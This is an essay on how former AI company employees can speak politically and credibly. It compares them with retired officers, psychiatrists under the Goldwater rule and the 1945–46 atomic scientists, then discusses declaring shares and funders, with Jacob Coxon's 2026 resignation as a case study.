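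Other parts of the reasoning do apply to former AI developers. A former developer's support gives a candidate unearned prestige from the developer's old company, and voters may find it hard to tell whether the person speaks for the company. Partisan activity can also harm people still inside an institution. One surveyed officer feared that partisan retirees would lead presidents to test officers' politics before promoting them to four-star rank. Similarly, if a company's former staff keep campaigning for one party, an administration of the other party might come to see the company as an opponent and distrust safety warnings from its current staff. Nobody has measured this effect, but former employees could harm their colleagues in this way without meaning to.

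The most discouraging part of the military experience is that retired officers who agreed with the norm set it aside because they thought the Constitution was in danger. Many people who leave AI companies over safety believe that the technology could kill everyone, so a norm that lapses in emergencies would rarely restrain them. A norm that is meant to hold would have to be one they could accept while believing that.

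### The Pentagon's attempt to punish Senator Kelly

The military norm relied almost entirely on persuasion until the Pentagon tried to punish a retired officer for speech. In November 2025 Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain and Democratic senator from Arizona, and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Kelly's statements "seditious", censured him and began a review of his retirement grade that could have cut his rank and pension. Kelly sued a week after the censure, and on 12 February 2026 Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment (Michigan Public, 2026).

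Kelly was a retired captain, a rank below admiral, and an elected politician when he spoke. By the standard several surveyed flag officers described, he had openly entered politics and could speak as a politician. Hegseth was therefore enforcing a much stricter rule than the norm as they understood it.

The government relied on Parker v. Levy, a 1974 Supreme Court decision described in Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). The Court upheld the prison sentence of Howard Levy, an active-duty Army doctor who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey orders to deploy to Vietnam. The justices reasoned that an army needs obedience and may restrict speech that civilians could freely make. Leon refused to apply this reasoning to retirees, writing that "No court has ever extended those principles to retired service members" (quoted in Air & Space Forces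 Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*).

The Pentagon appealed on 24 February. In April, 73 former admirals, generals and civilian heads of the armed services, who had served under presidents of both parties, filed a brief supporting Kelly. Reason's *Pete Hegseth Wants the D.C. Circuit To Let Him Punish a Senator* (2026) reported that they told the court they knew many veterans who were already keeping quiet for fear of official reprisal. They had taken Kelly's side and gave no count, so their statement doesn't establish how common this is. Still, people from the group the norm concerns argued against letting the Pentagon enforce it.

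At the appeal hearing on 7 May, the government's lawyer, John Bailey, argued that Kelly had shown a pattern of encouraging disobedience. He also argued that the roughly 2 million military retirees could resign their commissions to speak as Kelly had, according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members*. The government did not claim the same power over the 17 million veterans who have left the military altogether. Two of the three judges were openly sceptical. Judge Florence Pan asked whether retirees had to give up their status to repeat something that military academies teach, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US appeals court weighs Pentagon bid to punish Senator Mark Kelly*.

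The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), an article on the celebrity-news site RadarOnline that cites the court docket. There seems to have been no ruling since. Even if Kelly wins, the case may not settle what test applies to retirees' speech. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that Pan said the panel could uphold Leon's order without deciding that question.

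Former AI developers have reason to follow the case, though it would not directly protect most of them, because the First Amendment restrains the government and does not stop a private company from enforcing a lawful contract. The pressure on Kelly still resembles what OpenAI's departing staff faced before May 2024, when they could lose shares they had already earned if they spoke. Bailey's offer to let retirees resign their commissions is similar to telling a former employee that they may criticise the company once they give up the shares. In both cases the person is formally free to speak but stands to lose a great deal by doing so, and the organisation being criticised decides how much.

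### Psychiatrists and the Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists have a much narrower rule, adopted because some of them embarrassed the profession during an election. In 1964 *Fact*, a magazine published by Ralph Ginzburg, mailed a questionnaire to more than 12,000 American psychiatrists asking whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for office. About 2,400 replied, and 1,189 of them said he was not. Some offered diagnoses, including paranoid schizophrenia, though they had never met him. The magazine put the figure of 1,189 on its cover without indicating there that this was fewer than one in ten of the psychiatrists it had asked.

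Goldwater lost the election and sued for libel. In 1968 a jury awarded him $75,000 in punitive damages against Ginzburg and the magazine, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear Ginzburg's appeal. The psychiatrists who had replied paid nothing. The American Psychiatric Association had disowned the survey before it appeared, and in 1973 it added the Goldwater rule to its ethics code.

Under the American Psychiatric Association's Goldwater Rule, psychiatrists may explain psychiatric matters in general when journalists ask about a public figure, but may not give a professional opinion on that figure without examining the person and having proper authorisation to speak. A psychiatrist can tell a reporter what narcissistic personality disorder is, for example, but cannot say that a named senator has it. Psychiatrists may still donate, endorse, campaign and run for office. They may also call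 a president cruel or dishonest, provided they do not present this as a professional judgement.

#### Who it binds

The association enforces the rule only against its own members. Complaints go to the member's local branch, which investigates and can recommend a reprimand, suspension or expulsion. No prominent psychiatrist seems to have lost membership over the rule. An expelled member could keep practising, because state medical boards, not the association, license doctors. Computing's professional societies also have power only over their members and cannot stop those they expel from working.

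In March 2017, after Donald Trump's first election, the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee reaffirmed the Goldwater rule and interpreted it to cover professional comment on a public figure's behaviour or speech as well as formal diagnosis. Leonard Glass, a Boston psychiatrist who had belonged to the association for decades, resigned in protest. The American Psychoanalytic Association, a separate body, told its members that it did not treat their political commentary as an ethics matter. A psychiatrist who belonged only to the psychoanalytic association could therefore make comments that the psychiatric association prohibited its members from making.

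In 2017 Bandy Lee, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale, edited *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump*, in which 27 psychiatrists and other mental health experts argued that Trump's mental state made him dangerous. She had let her membership in the association lapse years earlier, so its ethics committee had no power over her. Yale ended her appointment in 2020, after she had commented on the mental state of Trump and his lawyer Alan Dershowitz. Lee sued, claiming that Yale had punished her for breaking a rule that did not bind her, and lost. Her case suggests that an employer can enforce a professional rule on people outside the body that wrote it.

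#### The dispute over the rule

Supporters say a remote diagnosis is likely to be wrong, because symptoms that look alike on television can have different causes. They add that it harms a person who never agreed to be assessed and encourages the public to use mental illness as a political insult. Patients might also worry that their own psychiatrists would talk about them.

Critics think the rule overstates how reliable interviews are. In 2018 the psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argued in *The Goldwater Rule* that direct examination is not always more accurate than other evidence, because people can conceal a great deal in an interview that long records of behaviour and reports from people who know them may reveal. Psychiatrists also assess people without meeting them in some court cases and for intelligence agencies, although the association can reply that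 a court or agency has authorised that work. Lee and her contributors went further, claiming a duty to warn the public, by analogy with a therapist's duty to warn someone whom a patient threatens to harm.

The analogy is weak, since a therapist in that position knows about the threat from a private examination. The critics seem to have a stronger point about accuracy. A politician who has given thousands of speeches leaves much more evidence than respondents to the Goldwater survey probably used. That weakens the claim that a professional can never judge from a distance, but it doesn't show that many psychiatrists would judge carefully during an election. Nobody has good evidence on whether the rule has raised trust in the profession, because there is no comparable group of psychiatrists who were never bound by it.

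#### How far this fits AI

Of the rule's two conditions, only the examination requirement is reasonable to apply to former AI developers. Someone who left a company in 2023 has not examined the models it trained in 2026, and their former job title can make a guess about those models sound like a finding.

Requiring former staff to get a company's authorisation before commenting on its model would be a bad idea, because the requirement would work much like a non-disparagement clause. The Goldwater rule requires authorisation to protect public figures' medical privacy. A company selling a model to millions of people has trade secrets, but no comparable claim to decide whether experts may judge its product.

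The Goldwater rule also has the advantage of being narrow. It restricts one kind of claim, so psychiatrists in both parties can follow it without giving up politics, and a reader can check a quotation to see whether someone broke it. It is much harder to tell when a retired general has become too political.

### The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1946

Atomic scientists had no norm for political conduct when they built the bomb, and they had to work one out while sworn to secrecy. Of the three cases, theirs is the closest to AI in subject matter, because they had made a dangerous technology, understood it before the public did and disagreed with the people in charge about how to use it.

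#### The Franck report

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory, at the University of Chicago, wrote a report against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. Their chairman, the German physicist and Nobel laureate James Franck, had joined the project on condition that he could later put his views on the weapon to senior officials. The committee also included the chemist Glenn Seaborg and the physicist Leo Szilard.

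Franck and his colleagues argued that the United States could not keep its lead in atomic weapons, because the basic science was widely known and Soviet scientists could repeat the work within a few years. They warned that a surprise attack would therefore begin an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement to control the bomb. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

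Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. That month an official panel of four scientists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

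The report did not change the decision, but its forecast was more accurate than that of General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The forecast came true partly because of Soviet spying, which the committee had not counted on. Nobody can test the report's other claim, that a demonstration would have made international control possible.

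These scientists spoke through official channels and kept the secret. The public saw most of the report only in 1946. Their restraint makes them easier to respect, but it also limited the argument about whether to destroy a city to a few dozen officials and scientists.

#### Lobbying Congress

After Hiroshima, the project's scientists could speak publicly within limits. On 12 August 1945 the US government published the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of how the bomb was developed. The report set out what project scientists could discuss and warned of severe penalties for disclosing more. Scientists who kept to it could give lectures or brief reporters without guessing which facts were still secret.

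Atomic scientists found a cause in October 1945, when the War Department's May–Johnson bill reached Congress. It would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House committee held one day of hearings, then a second after scientists protested. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill at first. Much of the opposition came from younger and less famous staff at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, who feared that military control would ruin research and make an international agreement less likely.

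Scientists at these sites had already formed local associations, which joined in November to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It was soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists and still exists. Its members rented an office in Washington, taught basic nuclear physics to legislators and gave talks to civic groups. In December Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped write the Franck report, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. The federation worked on legislation and public education but did not campaign for candidates, so members of both parties could take its advice.

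Senator Brien McMahon, a Democrat, introduced a rival bill in December 1945 with help from the physicist Edward Condon. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, placing the new agency under five civilian commissioners. The scientists had secured civilian control, but they lost on much else. Congress gave the military a formal liaison committee and, after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, added severe secrecy provisions, with the death penalty for the worst offences. Efforts at the United Nations to establish international control of atomic energy also failed.

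The scientists' share of the credit for stopping the May–Johnson bill is uncertain. Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) documents how hard they worked against it, but Truman was also losing enthusiasm for it and the Senate wanted its own say. Timing probably helped the scientists too, because Congress had to legislate on a subject that almost none of its members understood, and they were nearly the only people who could explain it.

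#### How far this fits AI

The federation's example suggests that an occupation with no licence or ethics board can organise itself quickly, and that a group will get a better hearing from both parties if it explains a technical subject and limits its demands to a few pieces of legislation. The disagreement over May–Johnson is also familiar. Famous leaders and junior staff both spoke as insiders, and fame did not reliably predict which of them Congress would finally follow.

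The atomic scientists differed from former AI developers in many other ways. They worked on a government project, and a declassified official report set out what they could say. No AI company publishes an equivalent for its former staff, though its public safety reports can serve a similar purpose. The atomic scientists also did not get rich from the bomb, so a senator listening to Condon did not have to ask whether the McMahon bill would raise the value of Condon's shares.

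The scientists' freedom also depended on the government's goodwill. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that examined his past associations and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. He could still speak as a citizen, but he lost access to the secret information his advice depended on. Former AI developers lose most of their access the day they leave, so their former employer has less left to take away, apart from their shares.

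### Likenesses and differences

These comparisons help least with private wealth. The military norm was written for people with pensions, the Goldwater rule concerns psychiatrists with no financial interest in the person they assess, and the atomic scientists held no financial stake in the weapon. None of these groups had to decide what members should disclose when a law they support could change their own wealth by millions of dollars.

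| | Retired flag officers | Psychiatrists | Atomic scientists, 1945–46 | Former AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | Oath to the Constitution, which many still feel bound by | Often a medical oath on graduation, with no legal force | Secrecy undertakings, but no professional oath | None |
| Chain of command | Ends in practice at retirement, though the government claims power to recall and discipline retirees | None | Army control during the war, with many civilian staff | Ends on leaving the company |
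| Pension | Yes, and the Pentagon tried to cut Kelly's | None shared by the profession | None tied to political speech | Usually none, but a company may have power over retained shares |
| Licence | None needed after service | State medical licence, separate from association membership | None, but secret work required a security clearance | None |
| Secrecy | Lifelong duty to protect classified information | Duty to protect patients' confidences | Criminal law, with the Smyth report marking what was public | Contracts and trade secret law |
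| Private wealth | Pension, and for some a later job in the defence industry | Usually no stake in the public figure discussed | No shares in the weapon | Often shares whose value depends on AI policy |

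## Saying in what capacity one speaks, and declaring money and help

Other occupations offer no model for declaring shares, so former AI developers have had to improvise. Those who speak publicly have to decide how to describe their old job and how much to reveal about who funds and helps them.

### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

People who say they act in a "personal capacity" claim to act for themselves, not for an organisation they are linked to. The biggest dispute over this claim in AI concerns Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is still its president. He and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation of AI. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that each gave $12.5 million and that the gifts made up half of their commitment to the wider network. The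 super PAC spent about $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and narrowly lost his congressional primary. Leading the Future denies wanting to stop all regulation and says it supports federal rules.

On 1 June, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that the Brockmans' support was personal, that the company did not direct the network or have visibility into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It added that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign.

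Few people outside the company seem to have accepted this. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, collected several objections. Teddy Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, argued that personal donations let a company "have it both ways" by disowning a gift when it is embarrassing and taking credit for it when that is useful. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" when describing what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it.

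The money is only part of the link between OpenAI and the network. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, joined Brockman in the early conversations that led to the network and helped set it up. Lehane says he has no role in its daily decisions and has given it no feedback since it launched. Brockman also told a reporter in February that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, which suggests that they were not purely private. However, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon says that the network and the company's policy staff hold opposite views on certain issues. Nobody has published a record of company money going to the network. The director of the network's nonprofit arm called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, but OpenAI denied it.

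Public evidence seems to support OpenAI's claim that it did not pay for the super PAC. Its claim that the two are separate is much weaker, because one of its senior executives helped create the super PAC's network and another, company president Brockman, is among the network's largest donors. A legislator who angers Brockman as a donor may have to negotiate with him on OpenAI's behalf a month later.

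OpenAI's researchers have also given money in a personal capacity. Fearn counted seven current employees who had donated more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter Leading the Future. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, an AI policy group, welcomed the gifts because they came from "the very people building this technology". Her praise depends on the donors' jobs, so people who object to Brockman's influence also benefit from OpenAI's name. But unlike a research engineer, Brockman can probably set OpenAI's lobbying policy.

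Someone who has left a company can more easily claim to speak only for themselves. They can't commit the company to anything or direct its staff, and the company has little reason to claim their donations as its own. The claim is weaker if they keep a consulting contract, a board seat or a very large block of shares, and they should mention any of these alongside the word "former". The claim also only tells the audience who authorised their words. Even a completely independent person may still make money if the audience believes them.

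### What a former title tells an audience

A former title is informative when it helps listeners work out what the person could have seen. "Former OpenAI researcher" could describe someone who tested the newest model last spring or someone who left before ChatGPT existed. Adding the team and dates of employment removes most of this ambiguity in a few words.

In 2026 two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, helped write a letter warning investors in SpaceX about the safety record of xAI, which SpaceX owns. WIRED described Adler as a safety researcher who resigned in 2024 and Hedley as a policy adviser who left in 2019. Neither description includes a job at xAI. Their time at OpenAI suggests that they have relevant knowledge of how a developer handles safety problems, but it gives them no inside knowledge of xAI. The letter relied on published incidents and press reports,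 so readers could check much of it without relying on Adler's and Hedley's credentials.

A job title starts to imply the company's backing when the company's name is more prominent than the job. An advertisement in which "OpenAI's Jane Smith" endorses a senator suggests that OpenAI approves, and a small "former" at the bottom of the screen hardly corrects that impression. A company logo on a slide has the same effect. Groups that call themselves a company's alumni can also mislead, because the audience does not learn how many former colleagues refused to join. Former developers have no equivalent of the military's advertising rules for retired officers, so they would have to ask the campaign for clear wording themselves.

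Modest descriptions can also mislead. A former leader who appears as "an AI researcher" may conceal that they approved the practice they now criticise. The audience needs to hear "I ran the research division until 2025 and voted for that release" more than it needs a job title, even though the fuller statement is harder to make.

Other people often label the speaker. Supporters and critics both called Jacob Coxon a whistleblower after he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He rejected the word, telling Hindustan Times that he had revealed no company secrets and was only repeating in public what researchers discuss privately. He was right to object, because "whistleblower" suggests that a person has exposed hidden wrongdoing, and an audience that expects this may mistake a general warning for a report of something the speaker witnessed.

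### What to declare

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a person's public judgement, so declaring one is not an admission of bias. Some fields routinely ask for such declarations. Many medical journals use a common disclosure form on which researchers report payments from the previous 36 months, shares, and help with writing the article. The American Economic Association asks people who submit papers to its journals to name any interested party that has paid them $10,000 or more in three years. The US House of Representatives asks outside witnesses whether they represent an organisation and whether they have received certain government money, but it does not generally ask whether they own shares in the companies under discussion.

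Former developers should most obviously declare any equity they have kept. Listeners need to know which company it is in and roughly how much it is worth, since $20,000 and $20 million create different temptations. The speaker should also say whether the company can cancel the shares or block their sale, because that gives the speaker a reason to go easy on the company.

Shares in a rival matter just as much, and people forget them more easily. Criticism that makes customers leave one company may send them to its competitor, and a former employee of two developers may have given up a stake in one but kept a stake in the other. When Adler and Hedley criticised xAI, a competitor of their former employer OpenAI, a careful investor would have wanted to know whether either still held OpenAI shares. If neither did, which may well have been the case, saying so would have helped Adler and Hedley.

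Some people who leave start a fund or a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, published *Situational Awareness* that June. The long essay series predicted very rapid progress towards AI that matches human researchers and urged the US government to prepare for it. He also started an investment firm focused on such AI and told his readers about it. Someone who invests in rapid progress gains if others come to expect it, although a sincere believer would naturally invest that way too.

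Speaking fees are smaller, but they can come from a trade association or company with a stake in a pending bill. Who paid usually matters more than how much, though a reader would want the amount if fees make up much of someone's income.

Donors are harder to declare, because a nonprofit's staff may not know who funds it. Adler and Hedley run Guidelight AI Standards, which assesses developers' safety practices, and WIRED described it only as "backed by private donors". Donors may want a law passed, own shares in AI companies, or both. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, funds work on AI risk and has also invested in Anthropic. If a nonprofit cannot name a donor, its staff can at least disclose whether any large donor invests in AI developers.

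Publicity help includes drafting the statement, arranging for others to spread it and booking interviews. Hiring a publicist is ordinary, and a junior researcher with hundreds of interview requests probably needs one. This help becomes relevant to disclosure when someone else pays for it, because the audience may think it is hearing from one troubled employee when an organisation with its own aims is also involved.

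### Jacob Coxon's resignation

All of these questions came up at once in the case of Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a residency for people new to AI and worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of text and images. He later moved to Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he posted his resignation and a warning, which brought him to public attention.

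He had a good answer to the suspicion that he was advertising his employer. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, and staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests, so he gave up his unvested shares. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and also said that he still held equity in OpenAI.

Critics soon questioned this account. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, reported that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic. It based this on a commentator's reading of a conference photograph. Both periods are under six months, so the disagreement does not affect the shares. The article also reported that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, and that three well-known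 advocates of AI regulation had reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. It conceded that none of this necessarily disproved what he said.

Coxon's account partly explains how quickly his resignation spread. He told Hindustan Times that he decided to leave by himself, then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who quickly amplified him. People who already knew about the resignation would naturally repost it at once. The scholarship, which came before his first job in AI, is evidence that he moved in these circles, but not that anyone directed him.

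On 9 September the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He replied, "Not at all." Two weeks later Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley and politics, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him. According to Asianet Newsable, the report was based on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI. Coxon is not on its public client list, and neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions.

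Coxon also told the *Washington Post* that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. RedState, another conservative site, reported this denial and his acknowledgement that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. It rejected the distinction between promotion before and after the post, because Baier had not limited his question to the time before it. The email is dated the day after the post, so it does not contradict what Coxon told the *Post*.

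The answer to Baier is harder to defend. If the firm was already booking interviews for him that day, "Not at all" was at least incomplete. He may have thought the question was about his decision to resign and speak out, which he says he made alone, or the firm may have started work within hours of the interview. Pirate Wires also reported, from one source, that the firm had arranged interviews for Nate Soares, who heads the research institute Yudkowsky founded, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm knew of the announcement beforehand, though it could have heard about it from Soares.

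The published evidence does not establish when the firm began helping Coxon, who paid it if anyone did, or whether it influenced what he said. Nor does it show that he invented or exaggerated his fears. Still, denying the help damaged his credibility more than the help itself did. He would have lost very little by telling Baier that he had decided alone and that a firm was now helping with interviews.

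The OpenAI shares came up again in November, when Rob Reich interviewed Coxon at an event hosted by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Reich asked whether keeping the shares undermined Coxon's credibility. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and agreed that it was "blood money". According to NDTV, he accepted that giving up the shares would strengthen his moral position, but said he would donate the money only if he thought it would change anything. When Reich pressed him, Coxon suggested people could also stop asking. Reich called this a dodge, and Coxon agreed. He has not disclosed how many shares he has or what they are worth.

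An audience learns more from his frankness than it would from silence, but he leaves out the most useful fact, the size of the stake. It is also unclear which way any bias would run, because the regulation he supports could lower OpenAI's value or, as some of his critics think, favour the largest companies. Coxon also told the Stanford audience that he was unsure he had been right to resign and might return to an AI lab. Someone who might apply to a developer again has a further interest to declare, because future employers may hear what they say.

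### Whether to name one's allies

Coxon's critics treated his links to other people worried about AI as evidence of a plot. In late 2023, people who work on AI risk policy had debated how open to be about such links. Many of them knew one another through effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career. One participant in the debate, who had worked in Washington, said that people there often withheld information for strategic reasons.

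Those who wanted more openness argued that the public was entitled to know who they were, who was behind each project and what they hoped to achieve, and that concealment would eventually damage their cause. One feared that officials would suddenly notice a close-knit group with a strong shared ideology inside government and, unable to tell who belonged to it, would suspect everyone. Others worried that openness would harm individuals. One participant was afraid that publishing an overview of people's names and past plans would make many enemies. Another replied that such a document would destroy trust within the community and might not be what public trust most needed.

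The argument is easier to settle if people name their own ties and not other people's. A former developer can disclose a grant, a job or a publicity arrangement without listing their friends. Beliefs and friendships seem too vague to declare routinely, and requiring it would punish people for who they know. Money and organised help are more specific. Coxon's group chat is a borderline case, and a sentence such as "friends who work on AI safety helped me spread this" would have covered it.

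If he had been open, opponents could have quoted his declaration as proof of coordination, and some surely would have. But they would have been repeating something he had told everyone, and reporters would have had nothing to expose.

### Whether disclosure corrects bias

Most advice about conflicts of interest assumes that listeners who know about a speaker's stake will allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars, seen briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. Where advisers gained from high estimates, the researchers told only some of the estimators, and the advisers knew whether their estimator had been told.

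Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16.50 per jar on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when the incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the incentive trusted the advice less and guessed about $6 below it, while uninformed estimators guessed a little over $3 below. That extra discount of less than $3 did not offset the extra $4 of exaggeration, so disclosure made the estimators' guesses worse.

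*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Some do it strategically, because they expect the listener to mark their advice down. Others feel that having warned the listener makes biased advice more acceptable. The paper also found that listeners corrected better when they could compare the biased advice directly with unbiased advice.

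Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments, including some in which an adviser would earn more if the participant chose the worse of two lotteries. Participants trusted the adviser less after hearing about the conflict but felt more pressure to follow the recommendation, partly because refusing would look like an accusation of bias. The pressure fell when a third party disclosed the conflict, or when participants could decide in private or change their minds later.

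Other studies found little effect in either direction. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters called their 2013 experiment *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In 2021, Susannah Rose and colleagues published a field experiment in which about 1,900 Cleveland Clinic patients received letters before their appointments. Some of the letters described the doctor's payments from industry. Patients who received those letters knew more about the payments, but they trusted their doctors about as much as other patients did and kept about as many appointments.

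These results may not fully apply to politics. A former researcher who exaggerates may have to answer for it in a later interview, whereas a student advising a stranger about coins has no reputation to protect. Listeners in the coin experiment also knew which way the adviser wanted to push them, while an audience told that someone owns AI shares may not know which way to adjust.

The experiments suggest that declaring a conflict of interest is not enough on its own. A speaker can add whether they think the law would raise or lower the value of their shares, and point to someone without a stake who has studied the same question. Where possible, the interviewer or committee chair should read out the declaration. Speakers should not assume that declaring a conflict has dealt with it, because a person who has just admitted to one may feel free to exaggerate what they say next.

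### Declaring, giving away or selling

Declaring a financial stake is easy, but it doesn't remove the stake. A declaration is most useful when it includes an amount, and people who dislike publishing their exact wealth can give a range, as senior US officials do on their financial disclosure forms. A speaker who refuses even a range is implicitly asking the audience to accept that the stake is small.

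Giving the shares away removes the personal gain and shows that the speaker will give up money for their beliefs, which was Reich's point to Coxon. But a sincere speaker can still be wrong about AI. The donor may also keep an interest in the share price, because someone who gives shares to a favourite cause still wants them to rise until the recipient sells. A pledge to give later, such as the one Anthropic's founders have made, changes even less in the meantime. The main problem is that a norm of giving everything away would fall hardest on people whose shares are most of their savings. Some would keep quiet to avoid being asked to do this, leaving the argument to people rich enough to ignore the demand.

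Former developers who sell their shares keep the money but no longer have a stake in the future price. Critics can still truthfully say that they got rich from the technology they now condemn, but that is no reason to expect bias about the next law. People who want to speak often cannot sell yet. Staff of private companies usually have to wait for a tender offer, and newly listed companies commonly bar insiders from selling for about six months. US officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can sometimes postpone the capital gains tax, but a former researcher who sells to become a more credible campaigner cannot.

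For someone who gives an occasional interview, declaring the shares and their rough value is probably enough. A person who works on AI policy full-time should sell their shares as soon as they lawfully can, and say in the meantime that they intend to. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) gives this some experimental support. It found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest often avoided having them when they could. Giving shares away deserves praise, but others shouldn't demand it.

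### A model declaration

A declaration has to fit into about half a minute and should put the job and dates first, because broadcasters cut from the end. The speaker can publish the full text online, attach it to written testimony and send it to the interviewer beforehand. This example is for Judith Marsh, an invented researcher who supports a bill requiring safety tests and now works for the Tollgate Fund, an invented nonprofit.

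> I tested models at Larkfield AI from 2023 until May 2026 and have seen none of its internal work since. I speak for myself. I hold Larkfield shares worth between $500,000 and $1 million, and this bill could raise or lower their value. I own no stake in its competitors. The Tollgate Fund pays my salary, and its largest donor also invests in AI companies. The fund also pays the publicity firm that arranged this interview. No contract stops me from criticising Larkfield.

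## Separating what one saw, what one judges and what one wants

Even listeners who know a speaker's old job, shares and backers must decide how much to trust each claim. Former developers usually mix four kinds of claim: things they witnessed, things colleagues told them privately, their own judgements and forecasts, and what they want governments to do. Having worked at a company gives them a large advantage over outsiders in describing what happened there, a smaller one in forecasting, and almost none in deciding what the law should be. Listeners cannot allow for these differences if the speaker doesn't separate the four kinds of claim.

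### What a listener may ask

A witnessed claim concerns something the speaker saw, did or read at work. A listener may fairly ask when it happened, what job the speaker had then, who else was there and whether a document records it. "The team cancelled the test" can be a witnessed claim, but "They cancelled it to save money" usually isn't, because the speaker is inferring the motive.

A report of what colleagues said is weaker than a report of what the speaker saw, since it depends on the colleagues' sincerity as well as the speaker's memory. People also tend to confide in those they expect to agree with them, so a worried researcher probably hears more worry than a cheerful one. Listeners can fairly ask roughly how many people said it, how senior they were, and whether any of them would talk to a journalist or a committee in confidence.

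The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), noted that laypeople who can't follow an expert's reasoning can sometimes check the result. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. A warning that AI "could" be catastrophic "soon" gives no date on which to check it. The speaker should give a rough probability, a deadline and a description of the event, and say what would change their mind. Nobody could confirm a forecast of extinction after the event, so it helps to add an earlier prediction that people can check, such as what models will be able to do by the end of next year.

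When a former developer states a political preference, listeners can ask for the reasons behind it and who would be worse off. Inside knowledge cannot settle which policy is right, because two researchers who agree that a model is dangerous may still disagree about whether to ban it, license it or make its developer pay for any damage.

One sentence can mix what a person saw, was told, judges and wants. Suppose a former tester says that management recklessly rushed a launch and the government has to step in. She could say instead: "The plan allowed four weeks for testing and we had nine days. My manager told me the sales team had set the date. I think we missed serious problems. I want a law that sets a minimum period." This is longer, but a legislator can check the nine days, ask the manager about the date, and disagree with the tester about the law without calling her a liar.

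### Jacob Coxon's resignation thread

Coxon explained his September resignation from Anthropic in a post on X and six further points. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* printed them in full. These are his main claims, sorted by kind.

| Claim | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| He did "pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic" | Witnessed | His own jobs |
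| "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Judgement | A standard he did not define in the thread |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Forecast | Progress that he said everyone had witnessed |
| AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Report of colleagues' views | Conversations, and some public statements |
| Executives and senior researchers "express fear privately" | Private conversation | Unnamed people |
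| "No other human activity poses this level of danger" | Judgement | A comparison with risks outside his field |
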